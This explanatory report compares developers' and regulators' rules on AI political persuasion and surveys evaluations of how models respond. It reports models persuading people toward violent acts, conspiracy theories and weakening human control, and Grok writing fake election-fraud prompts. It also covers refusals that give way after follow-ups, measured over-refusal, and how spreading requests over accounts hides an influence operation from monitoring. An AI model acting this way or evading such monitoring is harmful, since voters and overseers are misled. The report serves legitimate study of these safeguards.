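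The last test is likely harm, which a model can sometimes estimate, for example when a user asks for a text that glamorises starvation diets. In politics, the estimate depends on whether electing the candidate or adopting the tax would be a good idea. Few voters would want a company's software to decide that, and OpenAI does not train its models to choose which instructions to follow based on their own view of what is good for society.

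A model could try to fill these gaps by asking the user, but OpenAI's rule on illicit requests forbids asking about intent in order to decide whether to comply. This ban reduces protection only slightly, since anyone running a deceptive campaign would lie.

### Article 5 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act combines a technique test with a harm test. Article 5, which has applied since February 2025, bans a manipulative AI system only if all of these conditions hold:

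1. The system uses subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
2. The aim or effect is to distort people's behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
3. People take a decision that they would not otherwise have taken.
4. This causes significant harm to them or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

A separate clause bans systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or social or economic situation, again only where the systems cause or are likely to cause significant harm.

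If a company's chatbot tells a pensioner that her bank is about to fail and that she must move her savings today, and she loses the money by doing so, the case meets all four conditions. The invented library closure probably fails only the fourth condition. The European Commission's guidelines on the article mainly describe physical, psychological, financial and economic harms. A voter deceived by a chatbot may have suffered none of these, even if the chatbot deceived enough voters to decide a national election.

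The harm condition excludes ordinary advertising from the ban, and the Act's preamble adds that common and lawful commercial practices are not in themselves harmful manipulation. The article also applies more clearly to a chatbot that manipulates its own user than to a letter that a user prints and delivers. People who use AI for purely personal, non-professional purposes are exempt from the duties the Act places on deployers, so the Act probably wouldn't cover the resident even if she lied.

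A regulator can investigate harm after it happens, but a model has to answer within seconds, so developers' rules rely more on tests that the model can apply to the request.

### OpenAI's rule on political views

OpenAI ranks the instructions in its Model Spec by authority. Users, and companies that build products on the models, can override many of them, but not those at the "root" level, which include the rule on political persuasion. That rule forbids content "specifically designed to manipulate the political views of specific individuals or demographic groups", but allows political content for a broad or unspecified audience, whatever the candidate or cause. This wording dates from October 2025. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe later updates in December 2025 and August 2026 without mentioning any change to the rule.

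Three of the four examples that accompany the rule are fairly simple. The model agrees to write a persuasive speech on why Candidate X is the best choice in the coming election. It refuses to help a user turn John against the mayor by playing on his insecurities, and offers a persuasive letter that isn't personally targeted. It also refuses to write posts that stir up anti-government feeling among 18–25-year-olds in Great Britain by stressing their economic anxieties, and offers posts about personal finance and the economy for a broad audience.

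In practice, OpenAI's rule mostly restricts targeting, although the word "manipulate" suggests that it restricts technique. For example, it forbids a request for a letter to convince 32-year-old Black men to support abortion bans. The request doesn't call for deception or fear, and the rule would allow a letter with the same arguments and no stated audience. OpenAI describes the restriction as a cautious response to its models' growing ability to persuade, and is exploring how to let them help with more political content.

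In the fourth example, a man who is thinking of voting for Candidate X wants to test his beliefs and asks the model to change his view. He is 41, has two young daughters and is especially interested in how AI will shape the country. In the recommended reply, the model explains that it can't engage in tailored political persuasion. It then gives neutral information on AI policy and on matters that might interest a parent, followed by the general arguments that supporters of Candidate Y make.

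OpenAI marks two other replies as wrong. It considers a flat refusal unhelpful. The other reply appeals directly to the father's own concerns by arguing that Candidate X would be terrible for AI policy. That would create a loophole, because a user who wanted to manipulate someone else could pretend to be that person.

The loophole is real, since the model can't tell the father from a canvasser who has met him. But closing it deprives the father of a forceful argument that starts from what he cares about, which is what he asked for and what a good friend might give him. It does little to stop the canvasser, who can take the general arguments and add the daughters himself. The recommended reply also still involves some tailoring, because the model has to choose what to tell a parent who is interested in AI. In the experiment on social media by Velez and colleagues, choosing which points to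 present was enough to shift opinion.

The model may otherwise persuade a user who asks for it. If someone writes "Taxes are bad. Change my mind", the model should make the case for taxes, and OpenAI counts a polite refusal to persuade as a violation. This differs from the first draft presented in OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec* (2024), which had the default "Don't try to change anyone's mind".

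OpenAI has a separate rule against the model having an agenda. The model must never steer users towards its own aims by manipulating them psychologically, concealing relevant facts, selectively emphasising or omitting viewpoints, or refusing to discuss controversial topics. This rule covers more than the eight manipulative cues that Google's researchers counted, because a one-sided selection of true facts would also break it.

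However, the rule covers only the model's own agenda. A company that builds a chatbot on an OpenAI model can instruct it to answer as an opponent of affirmative action. If a user asks whether it believes in affirmative action, the chatbot should say no and argue against it. OpenAI acknowledges that the user may not know about the instruction. It applies a stricter standard to its own product, ChatGPT, where other companies' customisation must not introduce biases that undermine users' ability to form informed opinions. OpenAI's usage policies also forbid some kinds of intentional deception, but companies can still tell chatbots outside ChatGPT which side to take.

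The rule on political views has an exception for text that the user supplies. The Model Spec lists targeted political manipulation under "restricted content", which a model may translate, summarise or correct if the user has pasted it in and the model adds nothing objectionable. Read literally, the rules would let a model fix the spelling in the cruel letter to John if the user had already drafted it. OpenAI reasons that someone who already has the text gains little from such help and could get it from other tools.

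OpenAI's usage policies, which bind the customer, are stricter than the rules for the model. They prohibit political campaigning and lobbying, including generating political messages at scale. If a student with a class assignment and a campaign's speechwriter make the same request for a speech, the model should write both, but the speechwriter has broken the usage policies. This division makes sense because the company can look at a whole account, while the model has access to only one conversation. It also means that the ban protects voters only as far as OpenAI monitors accounts, and that a small local campaign may break it without realizing.

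A model may not follow its developer's written rules. In *SpecEval* (2025), GPT-4.1 scored 79% on average for following OpenAI's rules, but lower on avoiding political manipulation.

### Anthropic's move from topic to deception

Anthropic began with a topic test. Its *Updating our Usage Policy* (2024) stated that the company had always prohibited political lobbying and campaigning. The *Usage Policy* (2024), in force from 6 June 2024, banned using its models to promote a particular political candidate, party, issue or position, to ask for votes or donations, or to lobby officials over policy. The library letter breaks this rule, and an email asking a councillor for a pedestrian crossing arguably does too.

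Anthropic enforced the ban with automated systems and human review. According to its *U.S. elections readiness* (2024), the measures included modifying prompts on its own website, auditing what business customers did with its models and, in some extreme cases, suspending accounts.

On 15 September 2025, Anthropic dropped the blanket ban. Its *Usage policy update* (2025) explains that users had complained the ban limited policy research, civic education and political writing. The new rules allowed political advocacy but prohibited deception, disruption of democratic processes, and voter and campaign targeting. Anthropic described the banned activity as "misleading or invasive". The concern about invasiveness helps explain the targeting clause, which prohibited personalised targeting based on individual profiles or data. The clause clearly applied to a campaign that gave Claude a file of voters'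 details, but less clearly to posts for everyone aged 18–25.

The targeting clause lasted less than fourteen months. *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers* (Rijo, 2026) reported on 12 November 2026 that campaigns no longer faced a blanket ban on personalised vote targeting. A new section on deceptive campaigns took effect the same day. Anthropic had found that propaganda offices, state media and private companies were using Claude to operate groups of fake accounts and invented news outlets. The company had already prohibited this, but its *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) describes the earlier restrictions as scattered across several sections.

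The current version of Anthropic's *Usage Policy* concentrates on who is behind a message. It prohibits:

- fake personas, accounts or news outlets that mislead people about where a message comes from or how many people share a view
- hiding who sponsored content that aims to influence the public or officials
- networks of supposedly independent websites that exist to make search engines and AI systems repeat a claim
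- building or selling tools for any of these

These prohibitions apply to a shoe company's fake reviews as well as to a government's fake newspaper. A shorter section on elections also bans false or misleading information about candidates, parties, policies and voting. It bans using deception or intimidation to discourage people from voting, and sending voters mass automated messages that conceal their artificial origin.

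Anthropic's current policy also prohibits products and services that use "subliminal, manipulative, or deceptive techniques to distort behavior by impairing decision-making". The wording closely resembles Article 5 but does not require significant harm, so a chatbot that tricked voters with invented library closures would break Anthropic's policy but probably not Article 5. The clause does not cover a single letter, which is neither a product nor a service.

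Under Anthropic's 2024 policy, which applied a topic test, the company could recognise a violation from the request alone but had to turn away honest campaigners. The current policy moves away from that test and allows honest campaigning, but several of its prohibitions depend on facts that a request may not contain, such as who is paying. The model can therefore miss violations, and much of the job of detecting them shifts to the people and software that monitor accounts.

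Usage figures partly support the change. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) analysed 250,000 conversations from one week in 2026. About 0.51% of US conversations on the company's consumer app concerned elections or voting, and requests that broke its election rules made up about 0.002%, or one in 50,000. If violations are that rare, a ban on the whole topic would mostly stop legitimate use. But the count includes only violations that are apparent from a conversation, and a firm that hides its client from the public has no reason to mention the client to Claude.

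The constitution that Anthropic published for its models in January 2026 covers Claude's own influence on people. It prohibits Claude from exploiting psychological weaknesses or otherwise bypassing someone's capacity to reason. It also includes a check: if Claude is influencing someone in a way it would not be comfortable disclosing, something has probably gone wrong. This is a concealment test applied to the method of influence instead of the sponsor. It suits conversations between Claude and a user, because Claude has access to its own instructions. It is less useful when Claude writes a letter to John for a user, because the user is the one with something to hide.

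### Google and Meta

Google's main restrictions concern deception. The December 2024 version of its use policy for generative AI prohibits impersonating people to deceive, making misleading claims about democratic processes, and passing off generated content as solely human work to deceive. It does not prohibit campaigning. For the 2024 elections, however, Google restricted which election questions its chatbot would answer and referred users to its search engine. This was purely a topic test, and it applied even to neutral questions from people who did not want to persuade anybody.

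Meta has released its Llama models for anyone to download. The licence terms prohibit disinformation, fake reviews and passing off the models' output as human-written. But when someone runs a copy on their own computer, Meta cannot see their requests or cut off their access.

### Thresholds for the whole model

Developers can also test how persuasive or manipulative a model is before they release it. In late 2023 OpenAI made persuasion one of four risks it would track this way, on a scale from low to critical. A model at the critical level could convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest. OpenAI rated GPT-4o "medium" for persuasion in 2024.

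In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks it tracks and dropped its commitment to test for it before release. The revised framework focuses on severe harm, which means killing or gravely injuring thousands of people, or causing economic damage that runs into hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI instead addresses persuasion through the Model Spec, its ban on campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

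Five months later, in September 2025, Google DeepMind did the opposite and added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its *Frontier Safety Framework*, its policy for managing severe risks from advanced models. A model reaches the threshold if it can systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, enough that it could reasonably be expected to cause additional harm on a severe scale.

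OpenAI's position has some merit, because nobody knows how many points of attitude shift would add up to a severe harm. A company that measured 12 points instead of 9 would not know what to do about it. But the rules OpenAI relies on instead work only for models that it runs itself and accounts that it can watch. A test before release is also the last chance to find out how persuasive a model is before others can misuse it. Such a test may still understate the risk, because it would miss later additions such as the software Hackenburg and colleagues used to choose among a small open model's draft replies.

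### Five requests under three sets of rules

The table applies OpenAI's current rules and two versions of Anthropic's usage policy to five requests. OpenAI itself provides answers for all but the anti-smoking message. The Anthropic columns apply the general wording of each policy.

| Request | OpenAI | Anthropic, June 2024 | Anthropic, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech for a candidate | The model writes it, but the customer may not use it for campaigning | Prohibits it | Allows it if the content is not false or misleading |
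| Letter playing on a neighbour's insecurities to turn him against the mayor | The model refuses and offers an untargeted letter | Prohibits it as political advocacy | Has no clause on targeting; prohibits deception and intimidation |
| Posts stirring anti-government feeling among 18–25-year-olds | The model refuses and offers posts for a broad audience | Prohibits them as political advocacy | Allows them if they are accurate and the source is open |
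| Anti-smoking message for teenagers | The model writes it, since the targeting rule covers only political views | Allows it if it is accurate | Allows it if it is accurate |
| Recruiting pamphlet for a violent group | The model refuses and offers to explain how such pamphlets work | Prohibits it | Prohibits it |

The three sets of rules agree on the pamphlet and the anti-smoking message. The anti-smoking message is as targeted as the political posts, and it may well play on teenagers' fears about their health or looks. But it is acceptable because of its topic, and perhaps because almost everyone approves of its aim.

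Anthropic's rules on candidate speeches have changed the most. *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) lists creating campaign content among the legitimate requests that Claude should fulfil. The company had prohibited it less than two years earlier.

Anthropic's current usage policy has no clause that plainly forbids the letter to the neighbour if it contains no lies or threats and the sender signs it, although most people would find it nastier than an anonymous leaflet. The constitution does have Claude weigh the harm that a text may do to other people. Anthropic therefore relies on the model's judgement in this case, for which OpenAI has a written example.

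### Topic rules and technique rules compared

The best argument for topic rules is that they treat all sides alike. A model that refuses every campaign speech does not have to decide whether fear of immigration or fear of climate change is proportionate to the facts. Models may be poor judges of this. Lin and colleagues found that models made more inaccurate claims on behalf of right-wing candidates in three countries, and a model with uneven political knowledge could also be uneven in what it calls manipulative. People can also predict what a topic rule will do, whereas two reasonable people, or the same model on two occasions, may reach different answers about whether a letter exploits guilt or only mentions something the reader ought to feel guilty about.

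However, a rule that formally treats everyone the same still affects some people more than others. When a chatbot refuses to write speeches, a resident who writes slowly or in her second language loses much more than a party with paid speechwriters. A determined propagandist can use an open model instead, so a topic ban disproportionately stops people who wanted to use a mainstream chatbot for an ordinary purpose.

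Topic rules also fail to cover manipulation outside the chosen topics. OpenAI's rule on political views does not apply if the user wants to exploit John's insecurities to make him sell his house cheaply, even though John could lose far more from the sale than from changing his mind about the mayor. Some other rule would have to cover the sale.

Technique rules address the interference with another person's reasoning that people object to in manipulation, and they apply equally to politics, savings and health. But the techniques people find most objectionable have not proved especially effective. In Akbulut and colleagues' study, instructing the model to manipulate did not make it significantly more influential on public policy questions. People can accept this finding and still support technique rules if they think manipulation wrongs its target even when it fails. If their main concern is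 the result of an election, they should worry less about appeals to fear and guilt and more about large numbers of inaccurate or one-sided factual claims.

A refusal based on technique also mostly stops users who say what they are doing. A model can easily refuse a request to "play on his insecurities", but the user can rephrase it in a minute. Even so, the refusal comes with an offer to write an honest letter, which a user who was angry with John and had not thought it through may accept.

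On balance, banning a whole topic is justified for recruitment to violent groups, where even an honest text would be unacceptable, but not for elections, where most persuasion is legitimate. Rules against false claims and manipulative techniques suit political text better, and a model can at least partly check its own draft against them. Concealed sponsorship and fake grassroots support are more serious abuses than one letter that plays on fear, but a model answering a single request will usually miss them, so the developer has to look for them in how accounts behave.

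## How models respond when asked to persuade

Developers train models to follow their rules and add software to catch violations that the training doesn't prevent, but outside researchers regularly find requests that get past both.

### How a refusal comes about

Most refusals come from the model itself. After pre-training, a language model will continue almost any text, including a recruiting pamphlet. Post-training rewards some replies over others, sometimes including polite refusals. Anthropic uses post-training to make its models reflect a chosen set of values, such as treating opposing political views with equal depth. On its own website, the company repeats the instructions on political neutrality in a system prompt, which is a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the user's first message.

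A model trained this way generalises from its training examples to requests nobody anticipated, sometimes badly. For example, it may refuse to explain how to commit a crime but agree to write a speech urging others to commit it, possibly because few of the training examples resembled the speech.

The filters outside the model use classifiers, programs that sort text into categories such as acceptable and suspect. The developer can adjust them without retraining the model. Anthropic uses classifiers to detect possible violations of its policy and employs a team to investigate coordinated abuse.

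Many refusals are partial. For example, OpenAI's models should decline to write a letter that exploits a neighbour's insecurities, but offer an untargeted one instead. Similarly, ChatGPT now draws scenes of election interference as cartoons to reduce the risk that people mistake them for photographs, according to OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026).

A partial answer, such as a general case for a candidate, gives an honest user most of what they wanted. It also makes refusals hard to count, because the answer is still persuasion and a researcher has to decide whether the model refused or complied.

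### The Attempt to Persuade Eval

Researchers can't ethically test whether a chatbot could talk real people into terrorism. Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2025), in *It's the Thought that Counts*, measured whether models would try. Their test, the Attempt to Persuade Eval, comes from the AI safety organisation FAR.AI and needs no human participants. It works as follows:

1. The researchers give the model under test a statement and instruct it to persuade the user that the statement is right.
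2. A second model plays the user. Its starting belief in the statement is between 0 and 20 on a 100-point scale, so it begins by objecting.
3. The model under test replies, and the conversation can continue for several rounds.
4. A third model judges whether the latest reply was an attempt to persuade.

A persuasion attempt is any text with the apparent goal of shaping, reinforcing or changing someone's beliefs, attitudes or intended actions, whether or not it succeeds. Each reply counts as an attempt, a refusal or neither, and the attempt rate is the share of replies that are attempts. The automated judge agreed closely with human annotators.

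The test has 600 statements, 100 in each of six categories: harmless facts, harmless opinions (cake is better than pie), controversial opinions, conspiracy theories, statements that would weaken human control over AI, and plainly harmful acts such as kidnapping for ransom. Whether a high attempt rate is a failure depends on the category. OpenAI wants its models to argue for taxes if a user asks, so they are mostly behaving as intended when they argue for controversial opinions. Refusing to argue that cake is better than pie would be over-refusal. A high rate is clearly a failure only for the plainly harmful acts, and arguably one for conspiracy theories and statements that would weaken human control.

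In 2025 many models refused virtually every direct request for help with a crime, yet often agreed to persuade someone else to commit it. Gemini 2.5 Pro argued for joining ISIS, although recruitment to violent groups is one of the clearest cases for refusal in developers' rules. GPT-4o refused only 10–40% of the time on plainly harmful topics, depending on the kind of harm. Even Claude 4 Opus, one of the more cautious models, tried to persuade in about 30% of cases, according to *Frontier LLMs Attempt to Persuade into Harmful Topics* (2025).

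Kowal and colleagues think developers had largely overlooked incitement when they tested refusals. That seems likely, since the fix came quickly after the researchers told Google about their results. By August 2025, the newest version of Gemini 2.5 attempted persuasion on extreme topics more than 50 percentage points less often than earlier versions.

The improvement did not last. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (2026) reports the team's February 2026 tests of newer models. The table shows how often models tried to persuade on the plainly harmful statements.

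| Model | Attempt rate |
|---|---|
| Claude 4 Opus | about 30% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 35% |
| GPT-5.1 | near 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | near 0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, low reasoning | about 90% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, high reasoning | about 25% |

Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost every request at the low setting, including requests about mass murder and child sexual abuse. The wording of the instructions was only a small part of the reason, since the model still complied with 75% of requests when the instructions were plainer.

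Reasoning here means text that the model generates before it answers. More reasoning may have given Gemini 3 Pro more opportunity to recognise a harmful request, but GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 didn't depend on it, since they stayed near zero at every setting. The dependence is awkward for Google because less reasoning makes replies faster and cheaper, so anyone producing propaganda in bulk would probably choose the low setting.

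Results for one version of a model don't reliably predict results for the next. Attempt rates for successive releases of Gemini Pro rose and fell over a year with no overall trend. Gemini 3 Flash, a smaller model, made fewer attempts than Gemini 3 Pro, but in the previous generation the Flash models were less cautious than the Pro models. Developers have since replaced all of these models, and the newer ones may attempt persuasion more or less often.

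The near-zero rates also apply only to violence, abuse and similar harms. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 refused to argue for conspiracy theories or against human control only 15–20% of the time, though earlier versions hardly ever refused. In experiments by Costello and colleagues on later models, GPT-5.2 mostly declined to promote conspiracy theories, but Claude Opus 4.6 argued for them.

### How well models follow their developers' rules

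The Attempt to Persuade Eval applies the researchers' idea of harm, while *SpecEval* applies each company's own rules. *SpecEval* also uses the company's model to judge the answers, on the grounds that a model should at least satisfy its developer's rules by its developer's standards. GPT-4.1 averaged 79% across 46 OpenAI rules, with 20 test prompts for each. It scored lower on the rule about political manipulation.

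The researchers deliberately chose prompts that ranged from easy to hard, so that average doesn't measure how often GPT-4.1 breaks the rules in daily use. The score for any single rule is also rough, because with 20 prompts, chance alone can put it about 18 points above or below a true rate of 79%.

The automated judges could also be very literal. They failed several models for explaining how to perform CPR in an emergency, because OpenAI's rule called for a disclaimer and generic advice. Such a judge might also fail an honest letter to pensioners under the rule against manipulating the political views of a demographic group. GPT-4.1's low score is therefore a reason to look at its answers, but weak evidence that it manipulates anyone.

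Anthropic's tests produced much higher scores. In April 2026 it reported results on 300 harmful election prompts, such as requests for misinformation, and 300 legitimate ones, such as requests for campaign content. Models lost points for refusing legitimate requests as well as for complying with harmful ones, so a model that refused everything would score only 50%. Claude Opus 4.7 responded appropriately to all 600 prompts and Claude Sonnet 4.6 to about 599.

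Both models did worse in longer simulated conversations that followed the step-by-step tactics of an influence operation, a coordinated effort to sway the public through fake personas or invented content. Opus 4.7 responded appropriately in 94% of these tests and Sonnet 4.6 in 90%. If each attempt were independent, an operator who tried ten times would succeed at least once 46% of the time against Opus 4.7 and 65% of the time against Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic adds monitoring and a system prompt after release, which should lower the operator's chances.

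Anthropic also tested whether its models could plan and run an influence operation from start to finish without a human prompting each step. Its latest models refused nearly every task. When Anthropic removed the safeguards to measure the models' capabilities, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview each completed more than half of the tasks, although Anthropic thinks they would still need a good deal of human direction.

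Chatbots from different companies responded differently in tests by the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute at New York University. Lawrence Norden, one of the researchers, described the tests to Hendrix (2026) in the interview *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms*. All the chatbots gave general advice on making election content convincing. When the researchers then asked for 100 prompts that would generate fake evidence of election fraud, most of the chatbots refused.

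Grok wrote all 100. In one run, its reply stated that election disinformation was not a disallowed activity. Norden suspects that this came from Grok's published system prompt, which lists forbidden activities such as helping to build a nuclear bomb but does not mention elections. The remark did not appear in later runs, but Grok still wrote the prompts.

In the same study, researchers posed as people sympathetic to election conspiracy theories, and every chatbot disputed every theory, even under repeated questioning. Norden had expected the chatbots to give in, because they tend to agree with their users. But half of the responses contained an inaccuracy or a bad citation.

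### Voting advice in the 2026 midterms

A voter who asks a chatbot whom to vote for invites it to influence her directly. NPR, the US public radio network, tested how chatbots respond to such requests shortly before the midterm elections of November 2026. McQue (2026) reported the results in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, and Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) summarises the method.

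NPR asked Meta AI, Claude, Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini about election races in New York. It posed as a liberal concerned about abortion rights, a conservative opposed to gun regulation, and an independent worried about the cost of living. All five chatbots declined at first. After two or three prompts, every chatbot except Gemini gave both the liberal and the conservative a list of candidates who matched their views. None gave the independent a list.

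Researchers who study election chatbots call such answers "leaky refusals". OpenAI objected that NPR had set out to elicit a particular response and that most voters don't use ChatGPT this way. Anthropic's spokesman said that Claude had written its lists in response to the criteria in the prompts, and that requests for voting advice made up about 0.01% of US conversations with Claude during one week in September.

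Anthropic has a point about the criteria, since finding the candidates who share a voter's stated view on abortion is closer to looking something up than to persuading her. The criteria may also explain why the independent got no list, because nearly every candidate claims to care about the cost of living. Miyazaki and Hall found a similar pattern in Japan, where five models refused to recommend a party between 0% and 20.2% of the time, mostly when the voter had given no policy positions.

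Matching voters to parties can still favour one party. In Miyazaki and Hall's Japanese study, all five models steered voters with left-leaning positions to the Japanese Communist Party, even though other parties held the same positions on those issues. Miyazaki and Hall attribute this to the models' sources, because the party's website and newspaper were among the most cited, and the models often treated the newspaper as independent journalism. This bias can arise without any developer intending it, and a rule against endorsing candidates would not remove it.

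Yamil Velez, the political scientist who led the eight-week chatbot experiment, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that many voters would otherwise do no research at all, and that few people will spend hours at the county clerk's office. He would prefer tools that draw on a verified database of candidates' positions. Such tools would also fix much of the problem in Japan.

The refusals in NPR's test were weak, because a refusal that gives way after two follow-up questions stops only people who give up sooner. The test was small, and it does not show how often real voters get such lists.

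Accuracy is a separate problem. In October 2026, a study for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good checked seven chatbots' answers about how to vote. It found that 13.9% were outdated or inaccurate, and 5.9% had errors that could mislead a voter, for example into missing a deadline. Bot Mutiny reports that Claude gave wrong or outdated answers one time in three, compared with one in ten for ChatGPT.

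Anthropic replied that the researchers had partly used its API, which lets other companies' software use the model, so some safeguards may have been inactive. The nonprofit said it had compared answers from the API and the website and found them similar. An earlier audit by the company Forum AI found at least one factual error in nearly 36% of election answers from four chatbots, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026).

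These error rates are compatible with Anthropic's near-perfect scores because the tests measure different things. Anthropic's 600 prompts test whether Claude helps with the right requests, so a model that agrees to tell someone how to register can pass even if it gives the wrong date.

### Over-refusal and unequal refusal

Suppose 100 people ask a chatbot for a letter supporting a library tax and another 100 ask for a letter opposing it. If the model refuses 20 people on each side, it refuses too often but treats both sides equally. If it refuses 2 supporters and 12 opponents, it turns away far fewer people but gives supporters an advantage. Developers have to test for both problems because fixing one can worsen the other. For example, the easiest way to treat both sides equally is to refuse everyone, which maximizes refusals.

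Violations are so rare that even a low rate of over-refusal can affect more legitimate conversations than violating ones. Anthropic's figures for US conversations before the midterms imply roughly 400 violations per 100,000 election conversations. A model that caught all 400 but wrongly refused 1% of the rest would refuse almost 1,000 legitimate conversations, or about 2.5 for each violation.

A model that wrongly refused 1% of legitimate requests would still have about a 5% chance of refusing none of Anthropic's 300 legitimate prompts, so a perfect score can't quite rule out that error rate. Whether 2.5 inconvenienced users per violator is too many depends on the violation. Stopping a fake news network seems worth inconveniencing that many people, but stopping a single exaggerated leaflet doesn't.

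To test even-handedness, Anthropic gives its models prompts that express views from across the political spectrum and compares the replies. A model scores badly if it defends one position at length and gives the opposing one a single sentence. This detects bias that a count of refusals would not show, since a model can agree to write for both sides and still argue one side weakly. Opus 4.7 scored 95% and Sonnet 4.6 scored 96%.

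Anthropic has published the method and the test data, but it chose the prompts and decided what counts as balance. It is working with three outside groups on a broader review of how its models treat freedom of expression. One of them is The Future of Free Speech, a think tank at Vanderbilt University.

Researchers at Brookings, a Washington think tank, gave seven chatbots quizzes that place people on a political scale, and found it easy to get around the guardrails of most of them. Gemini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 repeatedly refused to answer. Refusing a quiz favours neither side, but it also keeps outsiders from finding out whether the model leans one way when it does answer.

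Unequal refusal does not by itself prove bias. If one campaign relies more on false claims than the other, a rule against false claims will affect it more, even if the model applies the rule fairly. The model's own errors could also lead to unequal refusal. Models tend to make more errors when they argue for right-wing candidates, so a model that checked its drafts for accuracy might abandon more of the right-wing ones. A fair test would need pairs of requests that are equally well supported by evidence, and people on the two sides would probably disagree about which pairs qualify.

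The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC, 2026) has proposed treating hidden political slant in AI output as consumer deception. Under a draft policy statement it opened for comment in July 2026, AI companies that distort their systems' output to serve undisclosed ideological objectives could be violating Section 5 of the FTC Act, which prohibits unfair or deceptive business conduct. The FTC argues that consumers reasonably expect AI systems to aim for truthful and accurate output, according to PYMNTS's *FTC Seeks Comments On Alleged Political Bias in AI Chatbots* (2026). It also warns that steering a model to comply with a state law, such as Colorado's AI Act, could still count as deception.

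The draft proposal is about distorted answers. An open refusal looks fairly safe under it because the user can tell that the model has declined, but an answer that omits one side's arguments without saying so looks riskier. The law firm Reed Smith (2026) notes that companies can comply by disclosing repeatedly, clearly and conspicuously that their systems put certain objectives ahead of what users expect. A long rulebook on a company's website would probably not be conspicuous enough.

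Civil liberties groups object to the whole idea. *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal* (Noble and Tsukayama, 2026) argues that the government may not make itself the arbiter of truth. The objection is serious because someone at the FTC would have to decide which political answers were distorted, and the agency's chairman has presented the policy as advancing President Trump's goals for American AI. The proposal could also increase over-refusal, since a company that fears an investigation into how its model discusses abortion can have the model decline to discuss it.

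### Whether open models make refusal futile

Anyone can download an open-weight model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour. They can then run the model without its developer seeing how they use it, and they can also retrain it. Built-in refusals offer little protection against retraining. After Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on harmful examples, it almost never refused. Since a small open model can also become a strong persuader, critics conclude that refusals inconvenience honest users without stopping anyone else.

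The usual reply is that refusals still make persuasive content harder to produce. Someone who wants to use an open model has to find one, get it running and perhaps retrain it, because open models also refuse some requests. In the Attempt to Persuade Eval, the small open model Llama 3.1 8B refused to argue for some conspiracy theories and controversial positions that larger commercial models argued for.

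Suppose a chatbot refuses 1,000 people who each ask for a manipulative letter. Of these, 600 give up, 300 reword the request until it works, and 100 switch to an open model. The refusals have stopped 60% of the people. But if the 100 who switched are professionals who each produce 500 letters, and the others wanted one letter each, the refusals have stopped only about 1% of the letters.

Both sides can therefore be right about different harms. Cruel letters to neighbours mostly come from people who act on impulse and want one letter, so refusing prevents many of these letters. Refusing does little to stop covert political campaigns, because the organised groups behind them have the time and money to work around it.

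Even organised groups do not always switch to other models. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that Iranian operatives had used ChatGPT for a propaganda campaign, although capable open models were freely available. They may have found ChatGPT better or more convenient. This case is not evidence of how common such choices are, because OpenAI cannot detect groups that use other companies' models or models of their own.

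### Why a campaign is visible only across requests

Ahmed (2026), in *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms*, describes how Iranian operatives used ChatGPT to create personas for seven fake journalists and write their articles. The operatives placed almost 100 fabricated stories in small and medium-sized news outlets around the world. Darren Linvill, a researcher at Clemson University, said the articles felt authentic enough for legitimate outlets to publish them.

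A request for one such article looks like thousands of others, because journalists, students and press officers all ask for news copy, and a novelist might ask for a reporter's biography. Each editor who received a story saw only one article from one apparent freelancer, so the editors were no better able than the model to spot the deception. OpenAI could look at the accounts and find that several supposed journalists were the same author.

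Repeated requests can be much stronger evidence of an influence operation than a single request. Suppose, using invented numbers, that one account in 100,000 belongs to an operation, and that an operation is twice as likely as an ordinary user to make a certain kind of request. After one such request, the odds that the account belongs to an operation are only about 1 in 50,000. Each further request doubles the odds if it is independent evidence, so after 20 requests they are about 10 to 1 in favour.

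If the operatives spread the same 20 requests over four accounts, each account reaches odds of only about 1 in 3,000, and none looks suspicious unless the developer links them.

Human review is also needed because, at odds of 10 to 1, about one flagged account in eleven belongs to somebody innocent, such as a press officer who writes 20 news releases a month. OpenAI lets political campaigns use its tools for everyday writing but bans campaign messages at scale, so whether a use is permitted can depend on volume. The company says it monitors use with privacy safeguards, restricts or closes accounts that break its rules, and has regularly published its findings since February 2024.

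Refusal may become more useful against organised campaigns as people hand over more of the work to AI agents. A model that writes a single article has no information about the rest of the campaign. An agent that runs the whole operation has to keep track of the invented journalists, their biographies and the outlets that have accepted their stories, so one model has all the evidence that was previously spread over many requests.

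## How a label is attached to generated text

Refusals and account monitoring stop some persuasive text from reaching anyone. The rest can be labelled by the company whose model generated it, the organisation that publishes it or the platform that displays it. Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act divides this work between providers and deployers. A provider offers an AI system under its own name, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT. A deployer is any person or organisation that uses an AI system professionally, such as a newspaper that has ChatGPT draft its articles. A private user, such as the resident with the library letter, is neither.

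### Article 50, paragraph by paragraph

Under the first paragraph, providers must design chatbots and other interactive systems so that people know they are dealing with AI. According to the European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), a sentence in the terms of use is not enough, and neither is calling the chatbot an "assistant". A provider can omit the notice only if an average member of the likely audience would have almost no doubt that they are dealing with AI, as with a coding tool sold only to professional programmers. The duty also covers bots on social networks, where people have less reason to expect a machine than on a chatbot's own website.

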